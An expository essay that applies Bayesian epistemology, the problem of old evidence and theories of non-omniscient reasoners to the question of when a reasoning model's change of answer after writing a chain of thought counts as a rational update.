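# Judging whether a reasoning model's change of answer is a rational update

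## Credence, deduction and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or trace, before it answers. Its final answer often differs from the one it would have given immediately. Philosophers have a well-developed theory of when a change of mind is rational, but they built it mainly for people who receive new information about the world, and a model that has only written more text has received none. The question here is whether that theory, or a weaker version of it, can still be used to distinguish good changes of answer from bad ones.

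Take a small case. Someone asks a model whether 7,391 is prime and makes it answer on the spot, and it answers "yes". Allowed to write first, the same model divides 7,391 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, gets a remainder each time, then tries 19 and gets exactly 389. Now it answers "no", which is correct, since 7,391 = 19 × 389. Nobody told it anything between the two answers, and it looked nothing up. The question and the rules of arithmetic had settled the matter from the start. So what did it learn? "That 19 divides 7,391" is the natural reply, and a sensible one, but the standard theory of rational belief has no room for learning of that kind. (A strong model may well get 7,391 right at once. The puzzle then comes back with a longer number.)

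### Credence and its rules

The standard theory of rational updating is Bayesian epistemology. Its basic notion is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident that it will rain. When applied to a model, "belief" and "credence" refer only to the result of a stated measurement, such as the share of "yes" among a hundred sampled answers, and imply nothing about inner experience.

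The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that a person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possibilities, and treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Then:

- $Cr(A) \ge 0$ for every proposition $A$;
- $Cr(\Omega) = 1$;
- $Cr(A \cup B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true.

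Credences that obey the probability axioms are coherent. For example, someone with credence 1/6 in each face of a die must have credence 1/2 in an even number.

The second norm, conditionalization, governs change. On learning $E$, and nothing else, the new credence in a hypothesis $H$ should equal the old credence in $H$ given $E$:

$$Cr_{\text{new}}(H) = Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(H \cap E)}{Cr(E)}$$

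When the same person hears that the die shows an even number, they rule out the odd faces, scale up the probabilities of the remaining faces, and raise their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

The best-known argument for obeying either norm is the Dutch book argument. It assumes that a credence of 0.75 in $A$ makes $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if $A$ is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has credence 0.75 in $A$ and 0.30 in its negation, so she pays $75 for a ticket on $A$ and $30 for a ticket on its negation, $105 in total. Exactly one ticket pays $100, so she loses $5 whatever happens. Any breach of the axioms exposes a person to a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which is called a Dutch book.

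The argument also has a version for changes over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three wagers, the third made later than the first two, that guarantee a two-cent loss for someone who does not conditionalize. One objection is that a sensible person may refuse to bet, and that losing money is more a practical failing than a failing of belief. For that reason, some Bayesians argue from accuracy instead. They count a credence as more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood, and show that for any incoherent set of credences, some other set is more accurate in every possibility.

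### Why the theory leaves no room for deduction

A proposition that is true in every possibility, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", is the set $\Omega$, so the second axiom gives it credence 1. The same holds for a tautology that fills a page, however hard it is to see that it is true.

Entailment works the same way. If $A$ entails $B$, every possibility in $A$ is also in $B$, and the third axiom yields

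$$Cr(B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B \cap \neg A) \ge Cr(A)$$

Someone who satisfies the axioms is never more confident of a premise than of anything that follows from it. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for being certain of every logical truth and having credences that respect every entailment. Whether arithmetic belongs to logic is debatable, but it hardly matters here, because anyone certain of the basic rules of arithmetic must be just as certain of everything that follows from them, including that 19 × 389 = 7,391.

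Conditionalization then closes the door on learning by deduction. Put a logical truth in the place of $E$ and the formula becomes $Cr(H \cap \Omega)/Cr(\Omega)$, which is just $Cr(H)$. The credence stays where it was. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bayesians usually treat the case of no new evidence in exactly this way, because they want to forbid people to change their credences arbitrarily. But the rule that stops a person from changing her mind on a whim also stops her from changing it because she has worked something out. (Scientists run into the same obstacle when they discover that a new theory explains a fact they have known for decades, which is the problem of old evidence.)

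The theory gives an odd result for the model and its number. The model's credence that 7,391 is prime should have been 0 from the start, so its "yes" was already a fault and its later "no" only corrected that fault. The theory does not distinguish between reaching "no" by trial division and reaching it by a coin toss, since both take the model from a credence the theory forbids to the one it requires.

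Most people have the opposite intuition about what is reasonable. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's Law, $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$. The formula is a tautology, but Pettigrew argues that she is surely not irrational if she is less than certain of it when she starts drawing the table, or if she grows steadily more certain as each of the four rows comes out true.

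A Dutch book against her does exist. If her credence is 0.6, she will accept 60 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if the formula is true, and since it must be true, she is sure to lose 40 cents. But to exploit her, somebody has to know that it must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that there is no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth, and that a person with no idea either way seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 than with a certainty she has no grounds for. That looks like a good reason to keep omniscience as an ideal for reasoners with unlimited computing power, as Pettigrew does, and to look for a weaker standard for all other reasoners, including a model that has to write out its divisions.

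### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, appends it, and starts again. The probability of a whole trace $c_1, \dots, c_K$ after a question $q$ is therefore a product:

$$p(c_{1:K} \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid q, c_{1:k-1})$$

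The model generates the tokens of the answer in the same way, using the question and the entire trace as input. Once the trace contains "19 × 389", that text is part of the input for every later token, including the "no", so a line of arithmetic can affect the answer. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different traces on different runs, and sometimes different answers, so a single switch from "yes" to "no" may be due to chance. Comparing probabilities is therefore safer than comparing single answers.

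Models write long traces because developers train them to, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reason this method became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026 is that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks.

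The Chinese company DeepSeek described an especially simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero produced 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the proper tags, and no weight to the individual reasoning steps. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

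Training of this kind rewards traces that end in a correct answer, so most changes of answer on checkable problems should be improvements. But the model writes "wait" because traces containing it tended to score better, and the reward did not depend on whether the next sentence supported the new answer.

Judging a change of answer requires measuring the model's answer probabilities before and after it. Let $F_k(a)$ be the probability that the model answers $a$ when a researcher cuts its trace off after $k$ tokens and makes it answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the trace before the first sentence and after each one by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. Cutting before the first sentence gives $F_0$, the answer distribution given the question alone, and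 cutting at the end of the trace gives $F_K$. The change to be judged is the one from $F_0$ to $F_K$.

$F_0$ need not be a wild guess, because it already benefits from the considerable computation a model does before writing its first word. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 still correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

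A different quantity goes by a very similar description. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, also track a distribution over answers given the question and a partial trace, but they let the model finish its reasoning:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{c_{>k}} p(c_{>k} \mid q, c_{1:k}) \; p(a \mid q, c_{1:k}, c_{>k})$$

The sum runs over every way the trace might continue. In practice they sample 16 continuations from each cutting point and count the answers.

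The two measures agree at the end of the trace, because no reasoning remains to average over, but they can differ widely at the start. Suppose a model cannot multiply two six-digit numbers immediately but gets the product right in 95 of 100 written attempts. Then $F_0$ gives the right product a probability near zero, while $p_0$ gives it 0.95. $p_0$ is a forecast of the answer the model will reach by reasoning, which a researcher obtains by running the model many times. It is a poor substitute for the immediate guess, and a study that uses it will find less change than one that makes the model answer before reasoning.

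### Three questions about a changed answer

If $F_K$ differs from $F_0$, one can ask whether the new answer is more accurate, whether the change is coherent, and whether the written reasoning caused it. In a sound proof the answer to all three questions is yes, which is perhaps why people tend to treat them as one.

Accuracy is the easiest to settle, since it takes only an answer key. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call it a "rescue" when the correct answer does not lead at the start of a trace but leads at the end, and an "escape" when it leads at the start and has lost the lead by the end. (They measure this on $p_k$, so a bad first guess that the model reliably corrects in writing does not count as a rescue.)

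An evaluator can check whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing the correct answer, but has to ask the model further questions. A model that has come to deny that 7,391 is prime should also affirm that some smaller number above 1 divides it, and some defensible rule of updating should permit the change from its old credence to its new one. To find out whether the reasoning caused the change of answer, the evaluator has to experiment by cutting the trace short or altering it and seeing whether the answer changes.

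A change of answer can be coherent, caused by the written reasoning, or an improvement in accuracy, in almost any combination. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4, asked whether 10,733 is prime, said it was not and gave the factors 3 × 3,577. But 10,733 is prime, and 3 × 3,577 is 10,731. GPT-4 and ChatGPT committed to "yes" or "no" in their first token more than 95% of the time, so the false factorization came too late to have caused the answer. A reasoning model could instead guess "yes" first, then write the same false product in its trace and switch to "no". The written reasoning would then have caused the change, and the model's beliefs could be fully coherent, since a number divisible by 3 is not prime, but the change would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

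In the 7,391 example, the model might instead add up the digits, get 21 rather than 20, and wrongly conclude that 3 divides the number. It then correctly answers "no" when asked whether 7,391 is prime, so the trace has improved the answer. But if the same model, asked to carry out the division, reports a remainder of 2 and still maintains that 3 divides 7,391, its credences are incoherent. The 2023 experiments found actual cases in which asking a model to think step by step led to the right answer through invalid reasoning.

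A model's answers can also improve without much help from the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. They cut each trace at every token, forced an answer, and measured the gap between the probability of the final answer at that point and its probability after the full trace. If the gap is near zero throughout, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote anything. Training raised accuracy, but the average gap shrank on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the trace ended up having little effect, a model trained to answer directly, with no reasoning, improved about as much. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, however, the trace reliably came to matter more, which suggests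 that models rely on their written steps when they cannot do the task without them.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a later test with results more favourable to the trace. Researchers gave models growing portions of their own traces, and in nearly every model and training run, the probability of the eventual answer rose as the portion grew. This is decent evidence that the models use what they write. But the probability is averaged over all the questions, and an average can rise steadily while the answers to many individual questions never change. To find out whether the written divisions changed the answer for 7,391 from "yes" to "no", one would have to alter that trace.

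## What a deduction can teach

To judge the switch from "yes" to "no" on 7,391 as an update, we have to say what the model updated on. Psychologists would call this "learning by thinking". Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, take the term from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and define it as gaining new insight through internal processes such as explanation, simulation or reasoning, without new external input. People clearly learn this way. Han and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (1989), who found that students who explained more of a worked example to themselves did better on later problems. They argue that language models do something functionally similar when they write out their reasoning, although a model that corrects itself without outside feedback sometimes makes its answers worse.

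But the term does not specify which proposition the learner has come to know, and conditionalization needs a proposition to use as $E$. The most careful attempts to identify one come from the philosophy of science and began with a puzzle about the planet Mercury.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, moves slightly forward with each orbit. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. They put the excess at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity that it should be 43. He later wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and physicists have counted the agreement between calculation and observation as strong support for his theory ever since.

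Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that Bayesians cannot agree with the physicists. Let $H$ be general relativity and $E$ the excess in Mercury's motion. By 1915 everyone concerned was certain of $E$, so $Cr(E) = 1$. It follows that $Cr(E \mid H) = 1$ too, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(E \mid H)\,Cr(H)}{Cr(E)} = Cr(H)$$

A fact a person already knows therefore cannot raise her credence in anything. Yet Copernicus argued from observations that astronomers had collected over millennia, and Newton from laws that Kepler had published long before.

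Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two problems. The historical problem is how Einstein's confidence could rationally rise in 1915 even though he learned nothing new about Mercury. The ahistorical problem is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for relativity today, even though thinking about it no longer makes any physicist more confident. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, sorts the cases further by whether the evidence or the theory came first, and whether one is judging when the theory was new or long afterwards. A reasoning model is in Einstein's position, because it has the whole question before it starts to write and we need to justify a rise in its confidence partway through.

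One reply is to ask how much Einstein's confidence in his theory would have risen if he had not already known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and then learned of it. Garber thinks some version of this may solve the ahistorical problem. Eells doubts that there is any definite credence a person would have had in such a case, since without the evidence she might never have thought of the theory. Either way, the reply does not address the historical problem, because Einstein did already know about the anomaly and his confidence still rose.

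### Garber's extra sentence

Garber's answer is that Einstein discovered an entailment. He already knew $E$, but he did not know $X$, the proposition that $H$ entails $E$, until he had done the calculation. If he could have a credence in $X$ between 0 and 1, he could conditionalize on $X$ in the ordinary way. But the assumption of logical omniscience seems to give every true entailment credence 1 from the start.

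Garber avoids this by changing what counts as a possibility. He compares two pictures of Bayesian theory, one as a robot scientist with a language for everything and the other as a pocket calculator into which a person enters only the sentences her problem requires. On the calculator, Einstein's problem requires only $H$, $E$ and $X$. Garber enters $X$ as an atomic sentence, so the probability function treats it as a single unit with no internal structure. The possibilities are then the eight ways of making the three sentences true or false. $X$ is false in four of them, so the axioms no longer require certainty about it.

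So far, nothing makes $X$ mean "$H$ entails $E$" rather than "it rained in Berlin". Garber therefore adds a condition:

$$Cr(H \wedge X \wedge E) = Cr(H \wedge X)$$

The condition expresses modus ponens, the rule that if $H$ is true and $H$ entails $E$, then $E$ is true. It rules out only one of the eight possibilities, giving probability zero to the case in which $H$ and $X$ are true and $E$ is false. Garber proves that even in a language with infinitely many sentences, some coherent credence function meets the condition and still gives nearly every entailment a probability strictly between zero and one.

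Here is an example with invented numbers. A physicist has credence 0.3 in a new theory $H$. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will turn out to entail $E$ if it is true, and a 0.2 chance if it is false. She is already certain of $E$, so only four possibilities remain:

| | $X$: $H$ entails $E$ | not $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ true | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| $H$ false | 0.14 | 0.56 |

She then does the derivation and learns $X$. Conditionalization gives

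$$Cr(H \mid X) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.14} \approx 0.56$$

Her credence in the theory has nearly doubled, although her credence in $E$ was 1 throughout. If she had found that the theory does not entail $E$, her credence in the theory would have fallen to 0.12/0.68, or about 0.18.

Garber also considered a simpler idea from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a person who discovers that $H$ entails $E$ sets $Cr(E \mid H)$ to 1 and then restores coherence as best she can. Many people would say something similar about a model that finds a contradiction in its own reasoning. But there are usually several ways to restore coherence, and some raise the credence in $H$ while others lower it. When $E$ is old evidence, the idea changes nothing, because $Cr(E \mid H)$ was already 1 before the discovery.

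Five years later, van Fraassen (1988) called Garber's response the main contender for a solution, then attacked it. Glymour partly accepted Garber's response. He agreed that the discovery of a structural link between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the degree of belief was at best a by-product and that philosophers should study the link.

### When the discovery should raise confidence

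Garber proved that learning $X$ can raise credence in $H$, not that it should. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.2 in the example, the same discovery lowers the physicist's credence from 0.3 to about 0.13. Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, points out that the entailment supports $H$ exactly when it is more probable if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. He gives an example where it is less probable, in which a theory of acupuncture turns out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift. A sensible person would then trust the theory less, because a theory of acupuncture that entails facts about gravity probably contradicts itself and so entails everything.

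Jeffrey then looks for conditions that guarantee a rise, with Newton's explanation of the tides as his example. Newton may not have known the details of the tides when he formulated his theory, but he expected it to yield the truth about them, whatever that was. Let $S$ be the proposition that the theory entails some definite claim about the tides, and $T$ that it entails the true one. A true theory entails no falsehoods, so $H \wedge S$ and $H \wedge T$ have the same credence. Jeffrey makes two assumptions. Newton did not rule out in advance that the theory entails something false about the tides, so $Cr(S) > Cr(T)$. And learning only that it entails something about them would not have made him doubt it. Then

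$$Cr(H \wedge T) = Cr(H \wedge S) \ge Cr(H)\,Cr(S) > Cr(H)\,Cr(T)$$

and dividing by $Cr(T)$ shows that $Cr(H \mid T) > Cr(H)$.

The second assumption is the weak point. In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Sprenger (2015) objects that precise predictions are a reason to work on a theory, which is different from a reason to believe it. A theory that makes precise predictions is, if anything, less likely to be true. This is a fair objection to the assumption as a universal rule, but Jeffrey's result is conditional and can still be applied in cases where the assumption holds. John Earman later proposed two alternatives. One requires $H$ to be more credible if it entails $E$ than if it entails neither $E$ nor its negation, which in Sprenger's view comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other requires certainty that $H$ entails either $E$ or its negation, which scientists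 with a new theory often lack.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, add a rival theory and replace entailment with adequate explanation. They assume that $H$ is more credible when it alone explains $E$ than when only the rival does or neither does. They also assume that when both explain $E$, $H$ is more credible than when only the rival does, and at least as credible as when neither does. It follows that learning that $H$ explains $E$ makes $H$ more credible.

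Eva and Hartmann (2019) showed in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that the four assumptions still allow a person to lose confidence in $H$ on learning that it explains the evidence and its rival does not, which is absurd. Making the "both" and "neither" cases equally favourable rules this out, but Eva and Hartmann prefer a simpler account. They think the proposition that matters is "$H$ is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for $E$". By 1915 astronomers no longer took seriously the other proposals for Mercury's orbit, such as an unseen planet called Vulcan and a ring of matter around the sun. If several good theories had explained the orbit, Einstein's success would have counted for much less.

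Call this proposition $U$. Eva and Hartmann assume only that $H$ is more credible if $U$ is true than if it is false. They also allow $U$ to become more credible without becoming certain, using a rule of Jeffrey's for uncertain learning, and derive

$$Cr_{\text{new}}(H) - Cr(H) = \big[Cr(H \mid U) - Cr(H \mid \neg U)\big] \times \big[Cr_{\text{new}}(U) - Cr(U)\big]$$

If $H$ has credence 0.8 given $U$ and 0.2 otherwise, and credence in $U$ rises from 0.2 to 0.7, then credence in $H$ rises by (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.3. The account fits multiple-choice questions well. For example, a trace that shows option B is consistent with the premises gives B little support until it also rules out C. The account leaves out the deduction itself, since the formula starts with a change in credence in $U$ and doesn't specify what would justify that change.

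### Two objections to learning from an entailment

In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument and attacks its extension from entailment to explanation. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. Kinney argues that if they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, the explanation should not make them more confident that the patient smokes, because they had already taken everything relevant into account. If they have only just learned those frequencies, the frequencies are new evidence and the problem of old evidence does not arise.

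The principle behind this argument comes from William Roche and Elliott Sober. Several philosophers have challenged it, but Kinney finds Roche and Sober's replies convincing. Kinney is probably right about doctors who have fully analyzed their data, but someone who has only a table of raw counts can still learn something by calculating the percentages. Once a model has computed the relevant percentages in its trace, a further sentence about how well smoking explains the cancer gives it no reason to become more confident.

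Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. Following Eells, he complains that Garber's reasoner suffers from "selective blindness", because she must be certain of every tautology in her language and yet may doubt an entailment of the same form. Garber had already replied that being sure a conditional is true is different from being sure it is logically valid. Anyone who dislikes the result can add a rule that makes the reasoner certain of the simple entailments too, and the rule will affect few of the entailments scientists care about. Selective blindness is also a good description of anyone who has worked out some consequences of her beliefs and not others.

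Howson's main objection is that Garber's account treats a truth of logic as the support for general relativity, whereas physicists almost unanimously hold that Mercury's motion supports it. Howson grants that discovering that the theory entails this motion almost certainly caused the rise in confidence. But a drug might also have made Einstein more confident, and nobody would say that the drug confirmed his theory.

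Howson's alternative is to calculate with objective probabilities that leave the observation of Mercury out of the background:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

General relativity makes the observed motion practically certain, and Newton's theory makes it extremely improbable. The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore enormous, so general relativity ends up highly probable unless its initial probability was extremely low. If the ratio were 1,000, odds of 99 to 1 against the theory would become about 10 to 1 in its favour. Howson also sees no need to give up logical omniscience. He notes that no machine can decide every logical truth, yet nobody weakens deductive logic for that reason.

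Howson's solution answers the ahistorical problem well but does less for the historical one. His ideal reasoner would have given relativity its high probability as soon as the theory was proposed, so, unlike Einstein, it would not have become more confident after doing a calculation. Eva and Hartmann set his solution aside because they are concerned with people's actual credences. For a reasoning trace, Howson's method gives the credence the model should have had before it wrote anything, and Garber's gives the model a reason to move to that credence.

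### What a trace could have taught the model

In a trace, the question plays the part of Mercury's orbit. It is old evidence, and any support it gives an answer was available from the start. (Some philosophers locate the ignorance in access to the evidence instead, and suppose that a mind stores what it knows in separate fragments.)

Some tasks closely resemble Einstein's. Asked to name the culprit in a detective puzzle, a model may try out a suspect and find that his guilt would account for the muddy boots mentioned in the first line. The entailment then runs from an uncertain hypothesis to a known fact, and a partial rise, like the one from 0.3 to 0.56, is appropriate. In arithmetic, the entailment runs the other way, from what is known to the answer. Let $Q$ be the question together with the rules of arithmetic, and $C$ the claim that 7,391 is composite, meaning not prime. Garber's condition,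 applied to the sentence "$Q$ entails $C$", gives

$$Cr(C \mid Q \text{ entails } C) = 1 \quad \text{whenever } Cr(Q) = 1$$

A model that has really learned the entailment should therefore become certain of the answer.

The model may have learned any of at least three things from the trace. The first is that the premises entail the answer. The second is that it found a derivation, meaning that its search produced something that passed a check. The third is only that it wrote certain words, such as "so it is not prime". The second and third are ordinary facts about one run, and they could have been otherwise. Conditionalizing on them needs no special sentence for the entailment, but the model still has to be uncertain about $C$, which logical omniscience rules out.

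Suppose the model begins with credence 0.4 that 7,391 is composite. Suppose also that its searches turn up a factorization that passes the check for 90% of composite numbers and, through slips, for 5% of primes. And suppose that it writes "so it is not prime" for 60% of composites and 40% of primes. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the choice:

| What the model learned | New credence that 7,391 is composite |
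|---|---|
| The rules of arithmetic entail it | 1 |
| A search found a factorization that passed a check | 0.92 |
| The trace contains "so it is not prime" | 0.50 |

Suppose the model's confidence in an answer rises from 0.4 to 0.92 after it writes 19 × 389. The new value is too low if the model learned the entailment, exactly right if it learned that it had found a derivation, and far too high if it learned only that it had written some words.

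The candidates differ even more when the reasoning is wrong. The model that switches to "not prime" on 10,733 does so because of a false factorization, 3 × 3,577. There was no entailment to learn, so by the first candidate it had no reason to switch. By the second, the switch may have been reasonable but unlucky, if the model checked the product and its checks rarely fail. If it ran no check, the only support for the switch is that the model wrote the factorization down. If a model rejects 7,391 as a prime because it added up the digits wrongly, its answer is correct and an entailment does exist, but the model did not learn that entailment from the bad sum.

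For a reasoner that makes mistakes, "a derivation was found" seems the best candidate. Similarly, a careful mathematician does not become certain of her own long proof on a first reading. But under this candidate, an evaluator cannot reach a verdict from a single trace. The evaluator also has to know how often the model's checks succeed and fail, and measuring that takes many problems with known answers. If the candidate is the entailment, the evaluator can simply check the proof. The third candidate requires very little of the reasoning. A model that wrote "so it is not prime" about every number would learn nothing from the words, but they might still raise its credence, much as Howson's drug would. Experiments are needed to find out whether models treat their own words as evidence.

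### Can computation add information?

Information theory seems to rule out all three kinds of learning. The data processing inequality is a theorem about a source $W$, data $Y$ that carry information about it, and anything $Z$ that one computes from $Y$ alone:

$$I(Z; W) \le I(Y; W)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. Processing $Y$, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot reveal more about $W$ than $Y$ already does. Let $Y$ be the question together with the model's weights, $Z$ the trace, and $W$ the correct answer. The trace then contains no information about the correct answer that the question and weights did not already contain.

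Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They mention AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules fit on a page and determine everything AlphaZero discovered, so under classical theory, its discoveries contain almost no information. That is clearly wrong for an observer who cannot work out the consequences of the rules.

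Their replacement measures information for an observer with a time limit $T$. Among all programs $P$ that run within the limit and assign probabilities to a dataset $D$, they choose the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(D)] \,\big\}$$

The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

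On this measure, deterministic computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time can work backwards to the seed, so it still sees only $k$ bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that the information grows by nearly $n - k$ bits for an observer limited to fast programs. However, all of this gain is randomness, which an observer can do little with.

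To find out when computation also creates structure, researchers trained language models to predict the output of simple cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells that a fixed rule updates 48 times. The models learned rule 15 quickly because its patterns are simple. They made no progress on rule 30 and could not distinguish its output from noise. On rule 54 they improved slowly and steadily, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation does not determine how much there is to learn from the result.

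The trace for 7,391 is an example of this. Multiplying 19 by 389 is easy, but finding those factors from the product is harder. A model that has to answer at once may not find them, but once "19 × 389" is in the trace, it only has to check a product. If the forced-answer probability of "no", the correct answer, rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the trace, its surprisal, $\log_2 1/F_k$, falls from 3.3 bits to 0.15, whereas for an ideal observer it is zero throughout.

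Epiplexity cannot be used to grade a single trace. Finzi and colleagues define it for whole datasets and estimate it from what a network stores in its weights during training, and writing a trace doesn't change the weights. The surprise calculation does apply to a single trace, but it cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky mistake. A model that adds up the digits wrongly and becomes 90% sure that 7,391 is composite gets the same 0.15 bits as one that finds the factors.

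## Choosing a standard for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient

A model that learns something by dividing 7,391 by 19 must have been uncertain of the result beforehand, but the probability axioms rule out that uncertainty. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that, to comply fully with the axioms, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) took up this problem, and several later proposals build on its answer or object to it.

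Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and computing it costs $50. It is sensible to give each digit a credence of 0.1 and guess. A good standard should permit those ten credences, but also explain why someone who could have found the digit for one cent would be at fault for guessing. A standard for reasoning models should likewise excuse a wrong "yes" from a model that has to answer at once, and specify how much work the model ought to do when it has time.

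Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects the reply, made by many Bayesians, that omniscience is only an ideal. He considers two readings of "ideal". If an ideal thinker is one with unlimited memory and speed, the idealization simplifies the theorist's work, as a frictionless surface does in physics, but that is no reason to accept an absurd result. If an ideal thinker is one who never breaks a norm of rationality, it doesn't follow that she knows every theorem, because "calculate faster" is not such a norm. Whether or not he is right about ideals, an evaluator needs a standard that an actual model could meet.

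### Possibilities not yet ruled out

Under the Dutch book argument, a person is irrational if her bets lose money in every possibility, so the result depends on which possibilities count. The accuracy argument has the same dependence. Hacking proposed counting every possibility that the person has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. He called all of these possibilities "personally possible". For example, a world in which 19 does not divide 7,391 is mathematically impossible, but it is personally possible for someone who hasn't done the division.

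Pettigrew, whose student with the truth table appeared earlier, developed this into a full theory. Let $v_w(X)$ be 1 if the sentence $X$ is true in world $w$ and 0 if it is false. A person's credences are acceptable if they are a weighted average of the worlds still open to her:

$$Cr(X) = \sum_{w} \lambda_w \, v_w(X), \qquad \lambda_w \ge 0, \qquad \sum_w \lambda_w = 1$$

In Pettigrew's example, the ordinary probability axioms come to constrain a reasoner one at a time, as she works out the logical facts that support them. The example has three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is in fact "$A$ or $B$". Before she has looked at how $C$ is built, she has eight open worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. She may then have any credences in the sentences, including a lower credence in $C$ than in $A$. Once she sees that $C$ is the disjunction, four of the worlds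 are ruled out, and her credence in $C$ must be at least as high as her credence in either $A$ or $B$ and no higher than the sum of the two. If she then learns that $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, a fifth world is ruled out, and her credence in $C$ must equal that sum.

When she learns a sentence she already had a credence in, she conditionalizes, as Garber's physicist did. When she instead notices how $C$ is built, she learns none of the three sentences, so she uses Pettigrew's more general rule. She assigns the worlds weights that reproduce her present credences, drops the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights until they sum to 1. If she plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker can find bets that lose her money in every open world. The rule applies to her whole plan for what to believe after each possible result, so a single observed change of credence seldom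 breaks it.

About one in nine numbers near 7,391 is prime, so a reasoner who knows only the number's size should start with a credence of about 0.11 that it is prime. Each failed division eliminates a possible divisor, so her credence should rise, to 0.22 after she tries 2, 0.49 after 7, and 0.62 after 17. These seven correct steps have taken her from leaning towards the right answer to leaning towards the wrong one. Then 19 divides the number exactly, and her credence drops to 0. A logically omniscient reasoner would have been at 0 throughout, so judged against that standard, each of the seven steps made her worse. She did nothing wrong by Hacking's standard, under which a model that stayed at 0.11 through seven failed divisions would be at fault.

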